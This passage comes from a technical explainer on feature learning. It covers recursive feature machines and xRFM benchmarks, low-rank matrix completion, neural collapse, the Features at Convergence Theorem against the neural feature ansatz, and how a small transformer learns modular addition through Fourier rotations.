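The RFMs took 40 minutes for the whole collection, and the neural networks took five hours on the same server. Feature learning accounts for only 1.6 percentage points of the RFM's six-point lead over the network, because the plain Laplace kernel was already well ahead. The gain from feature learning was generally larger on larger datasets.

Exact kernel machines also need a lot of memory and computing time on large datasets. The table K of similarities has n² entries for n examples, so for 70,000 examples it takes up about 39 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, and the time to solve the equations exactly grows faster than n². Iterative solvers reduce these requirements, and the 2022 tests used one for tasks with up to 130,000 examples.

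Another limit is that M applies the same linear reweighting to every data point. Suppose the answer depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single RFM marks all seven inputs as relevant, but its M cannot represent how the relevant inputs change with the sign of x₀.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems by dividing the data. Its algorithm fits an RFM for one round on a sample, takes the top eigenvector v of its AGOP, and splits the examples at the median value of vᵀx. It repeats this on each half until every group has at most about 60,000 examples, then trains a separate RFM on each group. In the example above, the first split is on x₀, and each group's RFM then learns that group's three inputs. Training time grows roughly in proportion to n log n.

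xRFM also adapts the kernel to tables. The Laplace and Gaussian kernels treat all directions alike at the start, including arbitrary mixtures of columns, although a column such as age or income usually has a meaning of its own. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore added kernels that measure distance column by column, and an option to keep only the diagonal of the AGOP. They choose among these settings with validation data, examples held out from training for this purpose. Validation data also settle when to stop: the algorithm typically runs for at most ten rounds and keeps the predictor from the best one.

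On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets, xRFM had the lowest error of 32 methods across the 100 regression tasks, where the goal is to predict a number. It also did significantly better than the original RFM on these tasks. On the 200 classification tasks, it ranked third.

Newer methods have since overtaken xRFM. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a competing model, includes the October 2026 leaderboard of TabArena, a benchmark with 51 datasets. The leaderboard has 99 entries, many of them the same method with different amounts of tuning. The best version of xRFM ranked 32nd on regression and 41st overall, level with a tuned XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. This version of xRFM won 54% of its comparisons with other entries, while the leader, Kumo-Tabular, won 95%. The top ten were all tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on many other tables.

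xRFM's score on the leaderboard also depends heavily on its settings. With default settings, it was only slightly better than a default random forest. Tuning it and averaging several tuned versions added roughly 300 points to its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. The best version still trailed the leader by about twice that many points.

### Recovering a low-rank matrix

The theory is more complete for linear predictors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) used linear RFMs to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, given that it has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few. For example, a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries, but 975 numbers are enough to specify it.

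The predictor here is itself a matrix Z, and the AGOP, taken over its rows, is ZᵀZ. Starting from M = I, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

- Among all matrices that agree with the known entries, find the Z with the smallest tr(ZM⁻¹Zᵀ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.
- Set M = (ZᵀZ)ˢ.

With M = I, the first step minimizes the sum of the squared entries of Z, which fills the blanks with zeros. The later rounds depend on the singular values of Z, the amounts by which it stretches its main directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If Z has singular value σ along a direction, M has the value σ²ˢ there, and the next round divides the penalty on that direction by σ²ˢ. This penalizes weak directions more than strong ones, so the weak ones tend to shrink until few directions remain.

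Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that if a round leaves Z unchanged, then Z is a critical point of a sum over its singular values, with the known entries held fixed. This means that small changes to the unknown entries have no first-order effect on the sum. For s below 1, the term for each singular value σ is σ²⁻²ˢ. With s = 1/2, each term is σ, and the sum is the nuclear norm, a standard substitute for rank. With s = 1, each term is log σ, which favors low rank more strongly. The proof adds a tiny positive constant to the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ to avoid dividing by zero.

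Radhakrishnan and colleagues also showed that this algorithm is equivalent to iteratively reweighted least squares, an established method for finding sparse solutions, so existing convergence proofs apply for s from 1/2 to 1. Guaranteeing that it converges to the correct matrix requires further conditions on the matrix and the known entries. They only conjecture that the version without the added constant recovers the correct matrix with high probability.

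The result also links RFMs to neural networks. For s between 1/2 and 1, a linear network with 1/(1 − s) layers minimizes the same sum when it fits the data with the smallest possible squared weights, so s = 1/2 corresponds to two layers and s = 2/3 to three. Gradient descent doesn't always find those weights, whereas the preference for low rank is built into the RFM's updates.

In experiments with matrices of up to 200×200, the version with s = 1 needed fewer known entries, sometimes thousands fewer, than three-layer linear networks or direct minimization of the nuclear norm. But on linear regression with only a few relevant inputs, s = 1/2 did best. The best exponent depends on the task, even for linear predictors.

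### Deep RFMs and neural collapse

A Deep RFM learns features at every layer, while the RFMs described so far learn features of the input only. At each layer, it fits a kernel machine to the current inputs, computes the AGOP M, multiplies the inputs by M^(1/2), and applies a nonlinear layer with fixed random weights. The output becomes the input to the next layer.

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, used this algorithm to study neural collapse, a regularity in classification networks. Late in training, the last-layer activations of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Measured from their common center, any two of K points have a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes. A weaker form of collapse appears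 in earlier layers. The usual theory treats the activations as free variables and leaves out the training inputs, so it cannot connect collapse to features of the data.

Deep RFMs collapsed in the same way on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After 18 layers, examples of the same class were almost identical. Multiplying by M^(1/2) produced all of this convergence, while the random layers pushed examples of the same class slightly apart.

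A linear predictor shows why. Suppose f(x) = Bᵀx gives the correct one-hot label y for every training example. Its AGOP is BBᵀ, and

(BBᵀ)^(1/2) x = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2)Bᵀx = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2)y.

The last expression depends on x only through its label. One multiplication therefore sends all the examples of a class to the same vector, and the vectors for different classes are perpendicular. For kernels that are close to linear, Beaglehole and colleagues proved that the distance from this arrangement shrinks by a constant factor at each layer until only a small error remains. For this to hold from the first layer on, they assumed that the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, and that no example is a linear combination of the others.

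Under those assumptions, a linear model can fit any labels, even random ones, and the examples would still collapse. Collapse on the training data is therefore not evidence that a model has found features that generalize.

Beaglehole and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in ordinary networks trained from small initial weights. Any weight matrix can be written as W = USVᵀ, where Vᵀ picks out input directions, S scales them and U rotates the result. The matrix WᵀW determines V and S, and the rotation U doesn't affect how tightly the classes cluster. In fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets, applying SVᵀ produced most of the tightening, and the nonlinear function contributed little.

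This links collapse to WᵀW, but the link from WᵀW to the AGOP depends on the neural feature ansatz, which held only approximately. The average cosine similarity between the two matrices was 0.74 for both the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the fully connected network on MNIST.

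## What the weights must satisfy when training ends

The neural feature ansatz is a conjecture, supported mostly by correlations in trained networks. The Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT) gives an exact formula for the same matrix, WᵀW, when a network trained with weight decay reaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. *FACT*, the 2026 conference version of *The Features at Convergence Theorem* by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, proposes the formula as an alternative to the ansatz. Belkin coauthored both this work and the paper that introduced the ansatz.

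### Deriving the formula

Let h(x) be the list of numbers that enters a layer with weight matrix W. For the first layer, h(x) is the input itself. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on training example i. With weight decay of strength λ, gradient descent minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where w stands for all the network's weights, including those in W. The theorem makes only one demand on the architecture, which is that W affects the output only through the product Wh(x).

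Let gᵢ be the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to that product. The derivative of ℓᵢ with respect to W is then gᵢh(xᵢ)ᵀ, and the derivative of the penalty is λW. At a stationary point they add up to zero:

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢh(xᵢ)ᵀ = 0.

Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ gives

λWᵀW + (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵀgᵢh(xᵢ)ᵀ = 0.

By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, ∇ₕℓᵢ. (If the network also has connections that bypass the layer, this gradient counts only the influence that passes through W.) Substituting it and dividing by λ gives the theorem:

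WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) h(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The vector −∇ₕℓᵢ is the direction in which changing the layer's input would reduce the loss on example i fastest. The formula multiplies this vector by the layer's input for that example, h(xᵢ), and sums over the examples. A layer at a stationary point therefore amplifies a direction strongly if its inputs already contain much of that direction and the loss would fall further if they contained more.

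Weight decay stops the network from fitting the data perfectly, so there is still some loss left to reduce. For example, the model f(x) = wx might have one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and the loss ½(w − 1)². With weight decay λ, the stationary point is w = 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.1 this is 0.909, so the prediction is too small. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is w(w − 1) = −0.0826, and dividing by −λ gives 0.826, which is w². A smaller λ would leave a smaller error and therefore a smaller gradient, but the formula would also divide that gradient by a smaller number, and at λ = 0 the result would be 0/0.

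The weights appear on both sides of the formula, since ∇ₕℓᵢ depends on them. This makes FACT a consistency condition, so we can't use it to calculate the features from the data alone. It also holds at every stationary point, including one where the network has only memorized its training examples.

### Gradients of the loss instead of the output

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, had already criticized the ansatz on different grounds. Suppose we multiply the second of a network's two outputs by 10 and change the loss function to divide that output by 10 before comparing it with the answer. Training proceeds as before and ends with the same W. But the derivatives of the second output are now ten times as large, so its contribution to the AGOP is 100 times as large. If the two outputs depend on different input directions, WᵀW can't be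 proportional to the same power of the AGOP both before and after the change.

Their remedy is to use gradients of the loss, which the change leaves alone. The result is the equivariant neural feature ansatz:

WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ)(∇ₕℓᵢ)ᵀ.

FACT also uses loss gradients, so it is unaffected too. The objection applies only to networks with several outputs, because rescaling a single output multiplies the whole AGOP by a constant.

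Ziyin and colleagues derive their version from a balance between gradient noise and weight decay. Gradient descent usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Noise in these estimates spreads out activations and gradients, while weight decay shrinks them. If the two effects cancel, and if activations and gradients have about the same length for every example, certain combinations of the matrices must be equal. To get full proportionality, they also need W, WᵀW and WWᵀ to stop changing on average. This can happen only if the updates to W no longer vary from batch to batch, which is rare when training on small batches. Ziyin and colleagues therefore expect the relation to fail in places, especially in early layers. In their experiments, stronger weight decay always improved the match.

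| Relation | Matrix compared with WᵀW | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Neural feature ansatz | ((1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₕfᵢ ∇ₕfᵢᵀ)ˢ | Proportional in trained networks, for a suitable s |
| Equivariant ansatz | (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₕℓᵢ ∇ₕℓᵢᵀ | Proportional when gradient noise and weight decay balance |
| FACT | −(1/nλ) Σᵢ ∇ₕℓᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ | Equal at any stationary point with weight decay |

### Comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained five-layer ReLU networks with squared loss until the loss on a batch fell to 0.001 or less. They then computed the Pearson correlation of each matrix with WᵀW. Away from an exact stationary point, the right-hand side of FACT, here called F, need not be symmetric. They therefore also tested (FFᵀ)^(1/2), which is symmetric and equals F at a stationary point. For the first layer they found:

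| Training data | Weight decay | F | (FFᵀ)^(1/2) | Square root of AGOP | Square root of equivariant version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.890 | 0.956 | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.001 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.793 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.896 | 0.943 | 0.722 | 0.714 |

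The formula for F is a theorem, so a correlation below 1 in its columns shows how far the network still was from a stationary point, not that the formula is wrong. The last two columns show that the ansatz fits these networks fairly well but misses part of the structure of WᵀW, and that switching to loss gradients doesn't help.

The comparison may slightly understate how well the ansatz works. Boix-Adsera and colleagues report that the square root of the AGOP did better than the plain AGOP, but the best exponent for networks this deep could be smaller than 1/2, as it is for linear networks.

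### A recursive feature machine built on FACT

The RFM's success with the AGOP could mean that this particular matrix is needed to find features. Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested this by replacing it with F. In a kernel machine with a ridge penalty, the coefficient αᵢ equals the remaining error on example i divided by nλ. With one output, F becomes

F = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) xᵢᵀ,

so λ no longer appears explicitly. After each fit, the algorithm replaces M with (FFᵀ)^(1/2). A more cautious version takes a kind of geometric average of F and the current M.

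On 120 of the tabular datasets from the original RFM tests, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM with F | 85.22% |
| RFM with F, averaged with the current M | 84.99% |
| RFM with the AGOP | 85.10% |
| Laplace kernel without feature learning | 83.71% |

The three RFMs are within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, and all are more than a point ahead of the fixed kernel.

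Sparse parity is a harder test of feature learning. Each input has 50 entries, each equal to a constant or its negative, and the label depends only on whether the product of k relevant entries is positive. With k = 4, there are 230,300 possible sets of relevant entries, and knowing any three of the relevant entries gives no information about the label. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used 500 examples for k = 2, 5,000 for k = 3 and 50,000 for k = 4. In all three cases, both RFMs learned the task, and their matrices were very similar and concentrated on the relevant entries. With only 25,000 examples for k = 4, the RFM based on F improved suddenly, much as a ReLU network does on this task.

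They also trained both RFMs on half of the addition table modulo 61. Both reached 100% test accuracy after a delay, and both learned the circulant pattern reported in *Emergence in non-neural models*. In this pattern, each row of a block is the row above shifted by one place. The RFM based on F often failed to converge here without the averaging with M. On some tasks, including sparse parity, it also became unstable if training continued after it found a solution.

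The AGOP is therefore sufficient for learning features in these tasks but not necessary.

### Why the two matrices usually agree

For one family of kernels, the similarity between the two algorithms follows from a short calculation. Inner-product kernels have the form k(xᵀMz), where k is a function of one number. For example, k(t) = t² gives the quadratic kernel. If k′ is the derivative of k, the gradient of the fitted machine is

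∇f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k′(xᵀMxⱼ) Mxⱼ.

Inserting this into the definitions of F and the AGOP gives

FM = Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ MxᵢxⱼᵀM and G = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ Mxᵢxⱼᵀ M.

The two sums differ only in the factors S and T:

Sᵢⱼ = k′(xᵢᵀMxⱼ) and Tᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₘ SₘᵢSₘⱼ.

Both factors measure how similar two training examples are. S compares the examples directly, while T compares their similarities to every training example. For the quadratic and exponential kernels, the cautious update of the RFM based on F simplifies to M ← (FM)^(1/2), and the usual update with s = 1/2 is M ← G^(1/2). If S and T are proportional, the two updates are the same up to scale.

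As a matrix, T is S² divided by n. As in the alignment analysis of gradient descent, a matrix and its square are often similar without being exactly proportional. Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked the relation on addition modulo 61 after the last round of the RFM based on F. A straight line fitted the two factors with R² = 0.987, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This agreement means that the solution found with F is also nearly stable under the AGOP update. The two algorithms can still find different solutions. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* reports that they learned different circulant matrices on the same split of the table into training and test data.

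### The RFM as a fit with a penalty on the weights

The comparison also suggests what an RFM is minimizing. A kernel machine is equivalent to a linear model on a fixed, possibly infinite list of functions ψ. With M = WᵀW, its predictor can be written as f(x) = v·ψ(Wx), where v is a list of coefficients. Suppose one trained v and W together to minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ + (λ/2)(‖v‖² + ‖W‖²).

For a given W, kernel ridge regression, which is the fitting step of the RFM, finds the best v. For a given v, setting the gradient with respect to W to zero gives FACT, the condition that the update based on F is meant to satisfy. The algorithm thus searches for a predictor that fits the data with small weights in both W and v. Since the AGOP update is close to the update based on F, Boix-Adsera and colleagues interpret the ordinary RFM as an approximate way of doing the same. This describes where the algorithm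 can converge, but it doesn't guarantee that every round lowers the penalized loss.

Gan and Poggio (2024) had made a similar claim in *For HyperBFs AGOP is a greedy approximation to gradient descent*. Their proof covers only a single training example and weights that start at zero. They also tested learning M with the AGOP and with gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 45.78% with the AGOP and 46.60% with gradient descent. On MNIST, it was 96.88% and 97.34%. The gradient-descent version also adjusted the reference points that the kernel compares inputs with, so the small differences may not come from M.

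### A task on which the ansatz fails

The AGOP is an average over the training data, so it depends on where those data lie. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used this to construct a task on which the ansatz fails almost completely. The function to learn is

y = τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄,

where τ is a small positive number. Nearly all training inputs are the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). With a small probability p, an input instead has four entries drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. The network has one hidden layer and squares its hidden values, so it can represent y exactly.

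At (1, 1, 0, 0), the gradient of y is (τ, τ, 0, 0). The last two entries are zero because the derivative with respect to x₃ is x₄, the derivative with respect to x₄ is x₃, and both variables are zero at this point. The AGOP of a network that has learned y therefore consists almost entirely of entries for x₁ and x₂, even though the term x₃x₄ has a much larger coefficient.

Weight decay has the opposite effect on WᵀW. A hidden unit with output weight a and an input weight vector of length b contributes a term of strength ab². For a required strength c, the pair a and b with the smallest a² + b² has b² proportional to c^(2/3). The entries of WᵀW for x₁ and x₂ are therefore smaller than those for x₃ and x₄ by a factor of τ^(2/3). The frequency of each kind of input doesn't matter, as long as the network fits both.

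For τ = 0.02 and p = 0.00001, the smallest weights that compute y exactly would give these diagonal entries:

| Matrix | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 0.0004 | 0.000017 |
| WᵀW | 0.058 | 0.79 |

The AGOP's values for x₁ and x₂ are about 24 times higher than for the other two inputs, while those of WᵀW are about 14 times lower. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units on this task for a million steps, with λ = 0.00001. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for F and less than 0.068 for the AGOP. They also proved that for any exponent s above zero, a suitable choice of p, τ and λ brings the similarity between Gˢ and WᵀW arbitrarily close to zero at every set of weights that minimizes the loss, so changing the exponent cannot fix the ansatz.

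The task is extremely artificial, since all but about one in 100,000 inputs are identical. It proves that the ansatz isn't a general law of trained networks, but it gives little reason to expect such a large failure on photographs or text.

The small ReLU network from Tansley and colleagues gives a milder failure with ordinary data. Its target is φ(x₁) + φ(x₂), where φ is the ReLU, and the inputs are equally likely to fall in each quadrant of the plane. With two hidden units, the network computes the target exactly if W is the identity matrix, which makes WᵀW the identity too. The target's derivative with respect to each input is 1 when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each input is positive half the time, and both are positive a quarter of the time, so the AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. Its eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4. No positive power of the AGOP has equal eigenvalues,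 as WᵀW does.

Even so, the cosine similarity is 0.89 for s = 1 and 0.97 for s = 1/2. A trained network can therefore have a high similarity and still clearly violate the ansatz.

Adding a third hidden unit that responds to x₁ + x₂ but has an output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold exactly with s = 1. The new unit doesn't affect the function, so whether the ansatz holds can depend on weights the network doesn't use. Weight decay would rule out this solution by shrinking the unused unit's weights to zero.

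Tansley and colleagues also showed that the AGOP is an unreliable guide to whether a network has learned the right function. Adding a constant to every prediction makes all of them wrong but leaves the AGOP unchanged. In the other direction, take the target

(1/n) cos(n²x₁) + x₂

for a large n. The model f(x) = x₂ is never off by more than 1/n. But the slope of the target along x₁ reaches n, so its AGOP is dominated by x₁, an input the model ignores altogether.

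### Depth and the exponent

Tansley and colleagues extended the result for balanced two-layer linear networks, where s is 1/2, to L layers. The AGOP of such a network is

G = W₁ᵀ ⋯ W_{L−1}ᵀ W_LᵀW_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁.

Because the layers are balanced, the innermost product W_LᵀW_L equals W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ. Replacing it turns the middle of the expression into (W_{L−1}ᵀW_{L−1})². Repeating this for each layer in turn gives

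G = (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ,

so s = 1/L for the first layer. If the weights start out balanced and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, this holds at every moment of training, even before the network has learned anything.

The linear RFMs that complete matrices corresponded to L-layer networks with a different exponent, 1 − 1/L. The exponents differ because M there replaces all the layers before the last, whereas the ansatz here concerns only the first layer. With two layers, both exponents are 1/2.

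Ordinary random starting weights aren't balanced, and without weight decay the imbalance between neighboring layers stays constant. Tansley and colleagues proved that weight decay of strength λ shrinks this imbalance in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is training time, so the ansatz with s = 1/L eventually holds. Their bound on the remaining mismatch shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt/L), which is slower in deeper networks.

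Their experiments used up to five linear layers followed by one ReLU layer, and tested the ansatz on the linear part. On a target with 20 relevant directions, the cosine similarity for five layers after training with momentum was 0.83 with λ = 0.00001 and 0.93 with λ = 0.01. With two layers it was at least 0.99 for both values of λ. But some of this similarity can exist before training, as in one five-layer network where it rose from 0.915 to 1.000.

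FACT has no exponent to choose. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 between F and W₁ᵀW₁ in fully linear networks of every depth from two to seven layers.

### Before training has converged

FACT gives little information about a network that is still learning. If the gradient of the penalized loss with respect to W is some matrix R instead of zero, the same derivation gives

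F = WᵀW − (1/λ)WᵀR.

With λ = 0.0001, the formula multiplies the remaining gradient by 10,000, so F can differ greatly from WᵀW even when the weights have nearly stopped changing. Boix-Adsera and colleagues saw this in their CIFAR-10 networks, where the correlation between F and WᵀW was low for most of training and then rose sharply to nearly 1. The symmetric version, (FFᵀ)^(1/2), had a somewhat higher correlation before that rise.

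FACT restricts the weights only once they stop changing, so it doesn't apply during the plateau in grokking, when they are still changing. It also doesn't apply to networks trained without weight decay, such as the one that took nearly a million steps to learn division modulo 97. Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest that the kernel version of the formula, in which λ cancels, might extend FACT to such networks through their neural tangent kernel at the end of training.

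## How a small transformer adds numbers by rotation

To find out what happens during the plateau in grokking, researchers need to know which features to measure. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified these features for one small network. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 and analyzed its final weights until they understood how it adds. Then they checked copies saved earlier in training to see when this method had formed.

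The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Nanda and colleagues call the method the Fourier multiplication algorithm, and it is also known as the Clock.

### The network

The input consists of three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. The training data are 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. The network has four parts:

1. The embedding, a weight matrix that turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers.
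2. An attention layer, which brings information about a and b together at the equals sign. It has four heads, and each head takes a weighted average of what it receives from a and from b. The weights in this average depend on a and b.
3. An MLP layer, which is a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, or neurons.
4. An output matrix that turns the neurons' activations into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer c.

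The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction. Its probability for each answer is proportional to e raised to that answer's logit.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network with weight decay for 40,000 epochs. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, was a single training step. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy stayed low and approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

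### Adding angles

For a frequency k, let wₖ = 2πk/p. The algorithm places the number a on a circle at the angle wₖa, so its coordinates are cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa). Both coordinates complete k cycles as a goes from 0 to p, and then repeat.

The embedding can supply these coordinates easily. With a one-hot input, multiplying by a weight matrix just selects one of its columns, so the matrix works as a lookup table and can store any values for the 113 numbers. The next step is harder. The angle-sum identities give the position of a + b on the circle:

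cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb).

These formulas multiply a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*, which no linear layer can do, so the attention and MLP layers have to compute the products.

The last step compares the result with every possible answer c:

cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))sin(wₖc).

For a given c, cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are constants, so the output matrix can store them as weights. The expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns. The network adds up such terms for several frequencies, each with its own strength αₖ:

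logit(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c)).

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) restates the algorithm in terms of matrices. Each number corresponds to a 2×2 rotation matrix, and multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for a + b.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the correct answer is 1. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3° and has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43). The number 5 is at 257.1° and has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give

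cos: (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin: (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78.

The point (0.62, 0.78) is at 51.4°, which is the position of the number 1. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Frequency | c = 1 (correct) | c = 0 or 2 | c = 3 or 6 | c = 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

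### Why the network uses several frequencies

Each frequency on its own gives the correct answer the highest score, 1, but two wrong answers come fairly close with 0.62. Which two depends on the frequency. When the scores are added across frequencies, the correct answer gets 1 from each, while each wrong answer's high score at one frequency is offset by low scores at the others.

The problem is much worse modulo 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal strength, the correct answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, would score 2.6.

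The smaller this gap is, the larger the strengths αₖ must be. For one answer to be a million times as probable as another, its logit must be 13.8 higher. A single frequency would need a strength of about 8,900, while five frequencies of equal strength would need only 5.7 each. Large logits generally require large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

### Evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves with 56 different nonzero frequencies, plus a constant. A random embedding would contain all of these frequencies in similar amounts, but the trained one contains significant amounts of only six. The later layers make substantial use of five of the six, which are called the key frequencies.

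Next they examined the map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. A matrix of this size can have a rank of up to 113, but this one has a rank of about 10. A sum of ten terms, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each key frequency, reproduces it with a residual below 0.55% of its norm. Each term also picks out a direction in the neurons' activations. According to the algorithm, the activations along these directions should be multiples of cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)). Those functions explain between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. At frequency 14, for instance, the activations along the cosine direction are approximately

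44.6 cos(w₁₄a)cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a)sin(w₁₄b).

The angle-sum identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they differ by about 2%.

The logits are a test of the whole formula. The network produces 113 of them for each of the 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million in total. The formula Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), with only five fitted strengths αₖ, explains 95% of their variance.

Most individual neurons are also simple. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of waves of a single key frequency and products of two such waves explains more than 85% of the variance in each neuron's activation. These neurons affect the logits only through waves of the same frequency.

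A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on the waves. Nanda and colleagues therefore ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a network and measure the effect:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
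| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Giving all answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raises the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency does no harm. The network's correct answers therefore depend on the key frequencies, and the network doesn't need the 5% of the logits' variance that the formula leaves out. That 5% even does slight harm, since replacing the logits with the formula lowers the loss, but the loss was already so small that the improvement matters little in practice.

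*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier write-up of the project, leaves two details unexplained. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that the neurons don't use, and one group of neurons doesn't belong to any frequency. These neurons are active for every input, so the ReLU has no effect on them, and their purpose is unclear.

Four more networks with different random seeds used the same algorithm but different frequencies, three or four each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the training fraction and the number of layers, and they found some version of the algorithm in every network trained with weight decay that generalized. The formula sometimes fit less closely, explaining 84% to 92% of the logits' variance in two-layer transformers and only 64% in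 a network trained on 80% of the table. Training can also produce other circuits that solve the same task.

### How the network multiplies waves

The algorithm needs products, and the attention layer can produce them because it multiplies its averaging weights by the information it averages. In this network, the weight that a head gives to a is close to

½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

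which explains about 98% to 99% of the variance for all four heads. The weight given to b is what remains, since the two weights add up to almost exactly 1. Suppose that β is 0 and that the head averages the values cos(wa) and cos(wb). Its output is then

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))².

Expanding the square gives the term −2α cos(wa)cos(wb), one of the products the algorithm needs.

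Two of the heads multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The remaining two heads have nearly opposite weights and nearly identical values, so their products cancel and the pair only amplifies the waves from the embedding. For frequencies 14, 41 and 42, most of the multiplication must therefore happen in the MLP.

A ReLU can multiply approximately. Nanda and Lieberum give the example

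ReLU(½ + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa)cos(wb).

The last term is a product, and the other terms can cancel when the output matrix combines many neurons. But Nanda and Lieberum call the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted". The 2023 analysis accurately describes the MLP's inputs and outputs but doesn't explain in general how the MLP turns one into the other.

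Later studies gave such an account of simpler networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and no attention on the full addition table modulo 23. Each neuron learned a single frequency w. For the numbers a and b, its input was proportional to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where the phase φ shifts the wave. Its output weight for answer c was proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), which has twice the input phase.

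The reason this works is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. Up to a constant factor, its contribution to the logit for c is then

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

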